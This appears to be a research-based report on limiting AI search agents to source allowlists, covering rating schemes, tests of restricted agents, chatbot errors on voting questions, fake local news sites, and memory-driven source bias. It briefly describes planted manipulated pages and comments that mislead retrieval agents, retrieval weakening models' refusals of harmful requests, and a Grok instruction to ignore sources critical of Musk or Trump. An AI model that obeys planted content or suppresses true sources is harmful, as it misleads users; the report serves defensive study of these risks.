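NewsGuard mainly tracks the most-used news sites and adds smaller ones with the help of staff in each country, according to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (Luehring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 12,000 domains. According to *MurkySky* (2025), a journalist scores each site on the nine criteria and contacts the outlet if it fails any of them, and senior editors then check the rating.

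*Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists the criteria's different weights. A site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. Correcting errors and handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly earn 12.5 points each, and avoiding deceptive headlines earns 10. Four transparency criteria, such as disclosing who owns the site, account for the remaining 25.

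NewsGuard rates a site as reliable if it scores at least 60 points. A site that failed the two heaviest criteria but met all the others would score exactly 60 and pass. There are probably few such sites, because an outlet that keeps publishing falsehoods is unlikely to be good at correcting them. But a developer building an allowlist for medical questions could reasonably require a higher score, or exclude any site that fails the first criterion by repeatedly publishing false content.

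NewsGuard tries to update each rating at least once a year, one of its staff told NewsWhip for *How NewsGuard monitors 8,000 websites to combat misinformation*. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) audited the database in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. Jana Lasser, one of the researchers, warns in a Complexity Science Hub announcement that a simple split into trustworthy and untrustworthy sites is sensitive to changes over time, and she recommends using the score itself. That isn't possible with an allowlist, which must either include or exclude each site, but a developer could at least manually review the sites within a few points of the cut-off.

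Media Bias/Fact Check rates outlets by hand, and has separate categories for "questionable" sources and for conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used these ratings to compile a list of 3,369 reputable news sites. They included sites categorised as pro-science, least biased, left-centre or right-centre if they also had high credibility and a high or very high rating for factual reporting. The list leaves out any outlet that the raters place further to the left or right, however accurate its reporting, so it filters by viewpoint as well as reliability.

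Outlets volunteer for the Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started. An outlet answers standard questions about matters such as its ownership, income and editorial rules, publishes the answers, and can have an outside auditor check them. The certificate therefore covers how the outlet works, not whether its stories are true, and excellent newspapers that never applied don't have one.

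Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a public table of sources they have repeatedly argued about, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". Some ratings depend on the subject, so an outlet can be acceptable for general news but doubtful on politics. A new discussion can change an entry. An agent that used the table as an allowlist would block every source missing from it, including those that may be missing only because editors have seldom disagreed about them.

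The first three of these schemes cover news and information outlets, so they are of little use for questions about lawn weeds. A developer who builds a gardening agent will have to find and judge gardening sites without them.

### Tests of restricted agents

Zhang and colleagues proposed blocking sites as a defence against planted comments and tested the drawbacks. They ran their 176 questions on Co-STORM with and without a block on eight sites with user-generated content. The agent did not search more to make up for the blocked pages, so it worked from fewer pages.

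| Average per question | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that dropping user-generated content degrades the quality of the reports, but a fall of 0.04 points is very weak evidence for that. They also doubt that their measures would detect the damage. A language model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the researchers think that such scores mostly reflect how well the agent's own model writes. The diversity measure may not distinguish a first-hand account from an official page. None of these scores measures whether the advice worked. Somebody who wants to cancel a Comcast subscription may well learn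 more from a former customer than from Comcast, and a report could lose that advice and still score 4.26. The test therefore suggests that blocking a few large sites leaves reports looking much the same, but it doesn't measure how much less useful they become. The researchers tested only one agent, and say that the effects may differ for STORM and especially for OmniThink, which retrieves fewer pages.

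A tight restriction leaves many more questions unanswered. The Icelandic service had a second mode, in which the model could use only an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs judged that web search addressed the question in 91.5% of cases and the archive in 48.5%. Of the 179 questions they reviewed in both modes, web search alone answered 82 and the archive alone answered 8.

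In 87% of the archive's failures, the model said that it did not have enough information. When the archive did cover a question, the answers were at least as good as those from the web. The reviewers considered 87% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers that addressed the question. They flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of all the web answers they reviewed. They flagged a source in 6% of archive answers, but the two rates are not comparable because the only objection they could make to an archive source was that it was out of date.

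This archive was an unusually severe restriction because nobody had updated it for 13 years and many of the questions were about a debate from 2026. An allowlist of live websites would leave fewer questions unanswered.

Restricting an agent to a respectable source may not make it better behaved in general. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini with no retrieval, with Wikipedia only, and with the open web. Retrieval did improve the factual answers of Llama 3.2, the only model tested for this. On questions suited to Wikipedia, its score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 with Wikipedia, and on general web questions it rose from 3.30 to as much as 3.68 with web search. Because the two sets of questions differed, these scores can't show which kind of access produces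 better answers.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how retrieval affects a model's response to prejudiced or harmful requests. The table gives averages over the five models, and higher numbers are better throughout. The open-web column shows results from two different agents.

| | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 87% | 66% | 63% and 64% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.10 | 3.14 and 3.03 |
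| Avoiding harm (1 to 5) | 4.73 | 4.24 | 4.20 and 4.21 |

Almost all of the deterioration came from adding Wikipedia retrieval, and opening up the rest of the web added little. Retrieving a single Wikipedia page had much of the effect, so the cause seems to be retrieval itself more than the quality of what the model finds. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a later study of mostly small models, found that even pages warning against a harmful act raised compliance with requests for it by 25% on average. Both studies show that a list of good sources won't restore a model's refusals, but neither tested whether a list protects an agent from being misled, because neither planted false content.

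### Missing answers against false ones

Restricting an agent to a list of sources means it gives fewer false answers but leaves more questions unanswered. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a false answer harms the user compared with a missing one. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Of 1,000 questions | Open web | List |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 900 | 700 |
| Answered with manipulated content | 45 | 3.5 |
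| Not answered | 100 | 300 |

The list prevents 41.5 manipulated answers and leaves 200 more questions unanswered. If both costs are measured against getting a good answer, the list is better when:

cost of a false answer ÷ cost of a missing answer > 200 ÷ 41.5 ≈ 4.8

Unlike someone looking for brunch, someone asking whether a herbicide is safe for dogs would presumably accept this tradeoff, because a false "yes" could kill the dog and a missing answer means calling the vet.

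The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the list covered only as much as the Icelandic archive did, and the rates of manipulation among answered questions stayed the same, a false answer would have to do about 10 times as much harm as a missing one. If attackers were ten times less successful against both, the original threshold would rise to about 48. This second case matters because most experiments guarantee that the agent sees a false page, whereas in ordinary use far fewer than 5% of answers may contain manipulated content. A strict list would then do more harm than good on many everyday subjects.

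An agent could also try the list first and turn to the open web only when the list has no answer. In the invented example, it would answer the same 700 questions from the list and perhaps 200 more from the web. If 5% of those 200 were manipulated, the total would be 13.5 false answers instead of 45, with no loss of coverage. The real result would probably be worse, because attackers succeed most easily on questions that reputable sites haven't addressed, and the agent would take those questions to the open web. The agent should at least tell the user which answers came from outside the list.

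Einarsson and colleagues recommend something similar for their own service. They had kept its archive off the list of preferred websites to test the web search separately, and reviewers noticed several answers that cited a weaker page when the archive had a better one. Adding the archive to the list would have little downside.

### Bad content on permitted sites

Source lists identify sources by web address, but one address can host many people's writing. In a national survey, 61% of the public rated Vísir, an Icelandic news portal, as politically independent, yet reviewers flagged its pages eight times in the web-search answers. Every flag for untrustworthiness concerned an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public rather than the newsroom's own work. Vísir keeps these pieces in a separate section, so a filter that matches paths could exclude them if their addresses show the section.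 Zhang and colleagues warn that blocking a fixed list of user-generated sites will miss other sites where the public can write, as well as ordinary sites that someone has hacked.

Advertisers can get onto permitted sites by paying for articles that look like news. Good outlets label these articles, but the agent's software may strip out the part of the page that contains the label. A high rating doesn't guarantee a label either. Labelling advertisements is one of four transparency criteria that together make up 25 of NewsGuard's 100 points, so a site that failed to do it could still score at least 75.

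Domains can also change hands. When an organisation closes and stops paying for its address, a stranger may be able to buy it, and the address stays on any list that nobody has rechecked. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the homepages of 70 of their 3,369 reputable sites, about 2%, no longer worked. Some of these may have had a temporary fault and others may still belong to their old owners, so the figure measures how fast lists go out of date rather than how often criminals exploit them. A developer can reduce the risk by removing dead addresses promptly and rechecking any site whose owner or subject suddenly changes.

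Restricting an agent to a list of sources doesn't make those sources independent, because permitted sites also copy from each other. Nearly a fifth of the news articles that Metales and colleagues examined had a near-copy at another outlet. If a news agency makes an error, an agent limited to ten good newspapers might find the error in all ten and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

Approved material also goes out of date. In the Icelandic archive, 16 of 262 reviewed answers relied on an article that a reviewer flagged as outdated. Editors had checked every article, but for readers in 2013. A live website's approval may be out of date even when its articles are current, because an outlet can change its owner or standards between ratings.

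### Good sources that never arrive

New websites and small local ones are especially likely to be missing from a list. NewsGuard starts with the most-used sites, which is sensible for a company that wants to cover most of what people read, but a village newspaper may be the only outlet that reported on a flood there.

Permitting a source doesn't ensure that the agent will use it. RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, is the country's most widely used news source, but the service's web search never cited it in 287 answers. In another run a few days apart, the researchers used the same questions, model and search tool but collected citations in a different format. RÚV received 50 citations with the list of trusted domains in the prompt and 50 without it. The researchers can't say whether the format or the timing made the difference. Developers should therefore test the exact version of the agent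 that users will get, and check whether important sources are missing as well as whether bad ones appear.

Many reputable publishers also ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the large AI companies' crawlers generally respect it. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, and it may have changed since.

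Some of these bans don't affect agents. Over half of the reputable sites barred GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, but a site can do that and still let agents read its pages. Bans on ChatGPT-User are more relevant, because OpenAI's software uses that name when it opens a page for someone using ChatGPT. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites barred it, while fewer than 5% of misinformation sites did.

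On the open web, this skews what an agent can read toward unreliable pages. Suppose a search finds 90 reputable pages and 10 unreliable ones, and the agent can't open 45% of the reputable pages and 5% of the unreliable ones. About 50 reputable pages and 9.5 unreliable ones remain, so the unreliable share rises from 10% to 16%. An allowlist prevents that shift but doesn't give the agent access to the closed pages. An agent limited to 100 reputable news sites might be unable to read 40 or 50 of them, and would have to rely on snippets in its search results, if the publishers allow them. Before adopting a list, a developer can have the agent try to open a page from every site on it and count how many load.

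## Narrow and pluralistic source lists

A developer can make a source list narrow or pluralistic. A narrow list contains a few sources that the developer regards as authorities on a subject. A pluralistic list includes sources that disagree, so the agent can report more than one viewpoint. Narrow lists work best for questions with one official answer, such as the last day to register to vote. They are riskier when the authorities have a stake in the answer, and they can't settle disagreements about values.

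### Short lists of authorities

The list in OpenAI's semaglutide example is narrow, but its five sources serve different purposes. The World Health Organization and the two health agencies summarise the evidence, and PubMed leads to the studies behind the summaries. The trial register also covers trials whose results were never published, which can reveal that the published studies make a drug look better than it is. An agent limited to a few leading journals would lack that check. However, PubMed includes small and badly designed studies alongside large trials, so the agent has to judge each one. Without forums, the agent will also miss patients' descriptions of a side effect that nobody has studied yet.

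Voting rules suit a narrow list even better, because election officials administer them. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT answers Americans' questions about registration, deadlines and voting locations using information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles the rules with state and local election officials and watches for changes. The answers also link to official websites. VoteMate, a nonpartisan voting assistant, also uses Democracy Works, along with Ballotpedia (an online encyclopedia of American politics), Congress.gov and similar sources, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*.

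Voters seem to like such tools. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) found that those who used the guide rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and said they were more likely to vote. But people may trust a tool that is wrong. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that users' satisfaction did not vary significantly with the quality or politics of the news outlets that AI search engines cited, so developers can't count on users to notice a bad list. Researchers at Stanford plan to compare VoteMate with leading general models on accuracy and neutrality, which would be a more useful test.

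A user can even limit the list to a single source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that before a school board election, David Rand, who helped test crowd ratings of news sites, uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum to an AI and asked which candidate best matched him. An outsider can't easily plant anything in a video that the user chose, but the video contains only what the candidates were willing to say in public.

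### Tests on voting questions

For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voters' questions in autumn 2026. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

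Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For one congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the website and found similar results.

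These figures don't show whether official sources help, because they don't link a chatbot's errors to how often it cited election authorities. Democracy Works may not explain ChatGPT's better result, because OpenAI announced that the service was live in the United States on 20 October, and the researchers may have collected many of the answers before then.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 on 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official rules. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong.

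Government sites supplied 60% of the citations, but models that cited them more were not clearly more accurate. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions, and 95% of its citations went to government sources. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 84% of the questions, with only 38% of its citations going to government sources. The other four models cited government sources more than half the time, yet they scored between 61% and 66%.

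This comparison shows that a model can cite official sources and still give a poor answer. Answers that cited nothing were worse, with only a third of them complete. The comparison can't show what would happen if a developer restricted one of these models to official sites, because the models differ in much more than their sources.

Many of the errors involved rules that had recently changed. Arizona gives voters five days after Election Day to fix a signature that officials can't verify. These used to be business days, but a temporary law makes them calendar days for the 2026 elections. Every model except Gemini gave the old rule. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a postal ballot. All six models got this wrong in at least one language.

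An allowlist of government sites would not reliably prevent such errors, because it would admit outdated official pages along with current ones. The researchers urge officials to find and remove their outdated pages. A service like Democracy Works should do better than a list of websites, because its staff monitor changes to the rules. Its users still depend on how quickly the staff notice those changes.

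Without a source list, chatbots don't always send voters to the authorities. In tests in 2025 and 2026, the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI often relied on crowdsourced websites instead. According to the center's report *AI and Elections*, Google's AI also began answering some questions with only a list of links around 2 February 2026, and didn't consistently advise voters to visit official state sites.

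### When the authority has a stake

Whoever controls the few sources on a narrow list controls the answer. This matters little for a voter registration deadline, because the officials who publish the date also enforce it, but it matters much more when someone asks whether those officials ran the last election fairly, because they would be judging their own work.

De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions about disputes of this kind, such as the security of voting machines. The models rejected the false or misleading claims in 91% of the English cases. They relied less on government sources than for voting rules, and 40% of their citations went to news media. The officials' critics were wrong in these cases, but an agent that could read only official sites would probably have given the same reassurance if the critics had been right.

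A new administration can also suddenly rewrite a health agency's advice, and every AI agent limited to that source would start repeating the new version. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a source run by people who are independent of the authority and would want to expose its mistakes. For elections, this might mean court records and a newspaper that has investigated officials well, and for medicines, a foreign regulator.

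### Kinds of variety

Anyone compiling a varied source list has to decide what should vary. Sources can differ in publisher, owner, viewpoint and evidence, and a list varied in one respect may be uniform in another.

Having many publishers is the easiest kind of variety to fake. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, investigated a network of sites for NPR shortly before the 2026 US midterms. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, says it covers the issues shaping communities in southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about one candidate, Sean McCann. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) explains that ten such sites each promoted a different Democrat, and that they belong to a group of 37 sites identified by the security firm VisionHeight. Each candidate also had a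 second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for them.

When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of the total. Google's products avoided promoting the sites. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. If one group does, an agent that found the same praise on the Beacon and on its companion opinion site would be relying on two publishers with the same owner.

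A publisher's name can also hide who owns it. The fake think tank that tried to influence chatbots on Israel's behalf presented itself as American, and according to Columbia Journalism Review, none of the 73 reports it published in one two-day period named an author. Someone compiling a list with a range of national perspectives might have counted it as American.

Newspapers with different owners may still depend on the same evidence. Few can afford a reporter in every capital or courtroom, so they pay news agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters for stories and print them with a new headline or a few cuts. Conversely, a single long investigation may draw on interviews, leaked documents and court files that independently support its conclusion.

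### Counting viewpoints

Counting the viewpoints on a list can be misleading, since a list with 98 conservative outlets, one liberal and one socialist would score three. A better measure takes account of how much of the list each viewpoint occupies. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the viewpoints' shares, then:

effective number of viewpoints = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the viewpoint of a randomly chosen source. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into a number of viewpoints. Three viewpoints with equal shares give 3, and a single viewpoint gives 1.

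Suppose the three viewpoints in a list have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. The first contributes 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.179 to the entropy, and the other two contribute 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230 each. The total is 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The list is therefore about as varied as one with two equally represented viewpoints.

The same formula works for publishers, owners and evidence. Suppose an agent finds ten articles, each from a different newspaper, about a council's plan to ban herbicides in parks. One company owns five of the newspapers and another owns three. Seven articles repeat the same agency report, and eight support the ban.

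| Way of grouping the ten articles | Shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| By publisher | 10% each | 10 |
| By owner | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 3.2 |
| By original report | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.6 |
| By viewpoint | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.9 |

A developer who checked only the publishers would think this was an excellent range of sources.

The score depends on how someone defines the viewpoints. Splitting "supports the ban" into "supports it for the insects" and "supports it for the dogs" would raise the score without changing any article. The formula also treats any two parties as equally different, whether they nearly agree or agree on nothing. And because an agent may use only a few of the sites on its list, it is better to measure the sources it uses in its answers than the list itself.

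### False balance

The main objection to pluralistic lists is that they can make a settled question look open. Suppose 97% of the experts who have studied a herbicide think it harms dogs and 3% think it doesn't. A list that represented experts in proportion would have an effective number of viewpoints of about 1.1. Giving each side half the list would raise that number to 2, but it would lead dog owners to underestimate the danger. Journalists call this false balance. An attacker could exploit it by inventing a rival view and demanding equal space.

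Defenders of pluralism can reply that a variety of sources is more useful for questions about disputed values than for settled facts. Whether the council should ban herbicides depends on how much people care about tidy parks, low taxes and insects, and experts can't settle that for them. An agent that quoted only the council's environment department would take a side without telling the user.

This reply seems right, but many questions involve both facts and values. An agent could split the question about the ban, using a narrow list to establish how toxic the herbicide is and a pluralistic list to report what residents, gardeners and conservation groups want. Someone still has to decide which facts are settled, and experts are sometimes wrong. A reasonable compromise is to include the best-supported dissent and say how few experts share it.

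The compiler also has to decide how much space each viewpoint gets. Equal shares favour tiny groups. It makes sense to base shares on expert support for questions of fact and on public support for political questions, though the latter could leave minorities with almost no space. If nobody decides, the shares will depend largely on how much each side publishes and how well its pages rank in search results, both of which a side can improve by spending money.

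Adding viewpoints can also lower the quality of the sources. Bot Mutiny reports that when Dewey Square Group asked chatbots about criticisms that candidates' opponents had made, the chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy sites, including some that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged. An agent that has to report an attack on a candidate will often find it on a partisan site. Whoever compiles the source list can avoid some of this by choosing the most accurate outlets on each side beforehand. The list of reputable sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compiled would not work for this, because it leaves out sites further left than centre-left or further right than centre-right.

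### What AI search cites

AI search engines rarely cite low-credibility news sites on ordinary questions, but much of the news they cite comes from a small number of outlets, which lean clearly liberal. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found this by analysing more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. About 9% of the citations were to news sources.

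The search engines may find more liberal outlets because those outlets publish more on the subjects people ask about, or because other outlets block AI crawlers, so the lean doesn't by itself prove that the search engines are biased. Such blocking may also help explain a finding by the British think tank IPPR. According to the headline of its *Revealed*, ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC.

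Different AI products favour different sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news.

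Each model also cited one news outlet more than any other: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and The New York Times for Grok. Someone who asks a second chatbot will therefore usually get different pages, but not necessarily different reporting. Yahoo republishes stories from many other organisations, including AP, so GPT and Claude could cite the same article at two different addresses.

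The models also differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini concentrated on positions. A pluralistic list would do little to help a voter compare policies if the agent searched it only for polls. Some models now cite Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

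Whether chatbots cite partisan or state-controlled sources depends heavily on the question. De la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sites in answers about voting rules, where official pages are plentiful. ChatGPT cited the fake local news sites when NPR asked about individual candidates, where real local news is often scarce. A study by the company Forum AI found that four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as China's Global Times and Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers about foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Global Times is a reasonable source for what Beijing wants people to think, but Forum AI objected that the chatbots treated such outlets as reliable.

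Balanced sources don't guarantee balanced answers either. Forum AI found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, although Grok used The New York Times more than any other outlet in the Senate study. The two studies used different questions and were done months apart, so this is only a hint that a model's slant can come from something other than its sources.

### Who chooses the sources

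Developers usually decide which sources their products favour. They know their systems and can correct a mistake within hours, but they also have their own interests. In early 2025, users discovered that the instructions for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". p4sc4l recounts in *Large language models demonstrably withhold, soften, or suppress true information* that xAI's head of engineering confirmed the change, blamed a single employee and said the company had reversed it once people pointed it out.

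Critics saw an attempt to protect the reputations of the company's owner and his political allies. In xAI's defence, it removed the line quickly and lets the public read Grok's instructions, which is more than many companies do. But one employee was able to change what a popular chatbot would take into account. The instruction was also worse than an ordinary blocklist, because it excluded any source that reached a particular conclusion, however good its evidence.

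Developers can avoid some conflicts of interest by using an outside rating firm, but this gives the firm a good deal of power, as a dispute over NewsGuard illustrates. Advertisers use NewsGuard's scores to choose which sites to buy ads on. In May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded the company's records. Ferguson writes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the aim was to find out whether anyone had engaged in unfair competition through boycotts or other collusion.

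The FTC then attached conditions to a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. Under the order the FTC (2025) approved, the merged company can't withhold advertising from publishers because of their politics unless an individual client asks it to. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, which is highly critical of the FTC, says the order also forbids the company to use outside news ratings. It adds that the FTC's first draft had no such rule, and that Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, had demanded that the order cover NewsGuard.

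The FTC argues that advertising agencies have coordinated their decisions about where not to advertise, which can cut the income of particular publishers. This is a serious concern when a few agencies buy a large share of all advertising. A site that loses one advertiser can look for another, but it may not find one if every large agency follows the same score.

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February, arguing that its ratings are speech and that the government should not decide what counts as the right balance of private opinion (NewsGuard, 2026). It accused the FTC of retaliation and cited remarks in which Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, spoke of using its powers to make publishers "do what we say". The FTC denied retaliating and said that NewsGuard had mischaracterised the remarks, according to Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026).

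NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge refused to block the investigation while the case continued because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. In April, the FTC closed the investigation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the FTC no longer saw a need for it after three more ad agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had agreed not to collude in using ratings to decide where to advertise. Neither the judge's refusal nor the FTC's withdrawal settled who was right.

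Both sides have a point that applies to AI agents. A rating is an opinion, and a government that can stop companies from consulting it gains influence over which outlets prosper. But if all the large AI developers excluded every site that one firm scored below 60, a mistake by that firm could remove a newspaper from most AI answers. Developers can guard against this without a government order by consulting several raters, telling publishers why they were excluded and letting them appeal.

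Governments could compile the lists. In a sense they already do when voters' questions go to election officials, and few people object. On political questions, the danger is that governments could use the lists to favor themselves. p4sc4l's post reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings and gave the government's official line on Taiwan. Even an elected government would have a strong interest in how agents describe its record.

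The public could choose the sources instead, through surveys like Pennycook and Rand's or through volunteer editors like Wikipedia's. No single company or party would control the result, but an organised group could flood an open vote. Crowds are also poor judges of unfamiliar outlets, so they might be most useful for reviewing a list that experts have drafted.

Outsiders can hold whoever compiles a source list to account only if they can see the list. Users caught the Grok instruction because it was in a text they could read. If xAI had made the same change in its search filter, the critical pages would have been missing from the results, and users would have had little reason to suspect the change.

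## Source lists fitted to the individual user

When one source list serves everybody, someone other than the user decides what the agent reads. A personalised list can arise in three ways. Users can name the only sources an agent may use, or they can state a preference that the agent weighs alongside everything else. An agent can also infer a preference from its memory, the store of facts it keeps about a user between conversations. Users know about the first two, but an inferred preference can change an answer without the user finding out.

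### Choosing sources by hand

ChatGPT's deep research feature writes long reports from many sources. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can list the websites they want and either restrict the research to them or let ChatGPT search the rest of the web while giving the listed sites more weight. A gardener could limit the research to a university's pages when asking whether a herbicide is poisonous, and allow the whole web when looking for tips on clover. Users can also change the permitted sources while the research is running.

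Google lets users prefer certain sites but not limit results to them. In August 2025 it let people in the United States and India pick sites for Top Stories, the block of news articles in its search results. Google's *6 ways to get a more customized Search experience* explains that the chosen sites appear there in addition to other results. In May 2026 Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, a version of its search engine that works like a chatbot. According to Google's guide for site owners, a chosen site is now "more likely to appear as a supporting link" in AI answers, with a badge beside it. Google describes this as an effect on links, so a chosen site may have little influence on the wording of the answer.

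On 1 December 2026 Google merged these choices with the sites that people follow in Discover, its feed of suggested articles, and called the result Favorites. Keverenge (2026), in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*, reports that existing choices carry over automatically in both directions. This saves effort, but Google may then use a preference for a purpose the user did not have in mind. Someone who followed a celebrity gossip site for fun may not want Google to favour it in answers about a celebrity's medical advice.

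Google counted nearly 90,000 different sites chosen through the feature in December 2025 and more than 345,000 by the following May. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, published that May, also reported that people are twice as likely to click on a site they have chosen. That figure is weak evidence that the feature changes what people read, because they presumably choose sites they already like, and it doesn't measure whether those sites are accurate.

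The search engine Kagi gives users finer control. Kagi's *Website Info & Personalized Results* lists five settings for any website: block it, lower it, leave it alone, raise it, or pin it to the top of the results. Users can see all their settings in one place and switch them off for a single search.

### What one remembered sentence can do

Inferred preferences are harder to study because companies rarely let outsiders control what an agent remembers. Hagar (2026) avoided this problem in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* by building an agent from open-source software, whose memory he could change while keeping everything else the same.

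He asked five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections: what the consequences would be, whether fraud was likely to play a role, how voters could stay informed, whether any recent stories might affect the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party would win the Senate. The agent's search tool returned a fixed set of ten articles for each question. Three came from publishers that the media rating company AllSides rates as left-leaning, three from centrist publishers and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory, such as an unsupported allegation that fabricated postal ballots had changed Senate results in Nevada. The agent saw each article's title, web address and first 40 words, and could open the full text.

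In one of the ten memory conditions, the agent had no memory of the user. In each of the others, it received a short note that a user would not have seen, just before the question. Two notes gave the user's party, Republican or Democrat. Two gave an occupation, college professor or real estate broker, because professors in the United States tend to be Democrats and brokers Republicans. Three named a publisher the user liked to read, one each from the left, centre and right. Another described the user as distrusting the mainstream media and developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. The last was a placebo about a houseplant the user kept on their desk. None of the notes included instructions for using the information.

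Hagar tested three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5). Each model answered every question ten times in every condition, for a total of 3,000 trials. He shuffled the articles between repetitions but kept the same order across conditions, so he could compare a model's answers between trials in which only the memory differed.

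To measure political lean, he looked at the first three articles that each answer cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles cited, up to three

Each answer gets a score from −1, where all the articles it cites lean left, to +1, where they all lean right. An answer that cites two right-leaning articles and one left-leaning one scores +0.33. Articles with false claims count as neither left-leaning nor right-leaning. The table shows how much each memory changed the results, averaged over the six models.

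| Memory | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Republican | Balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
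| Democrat | Balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts the media | Balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts the media | False article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

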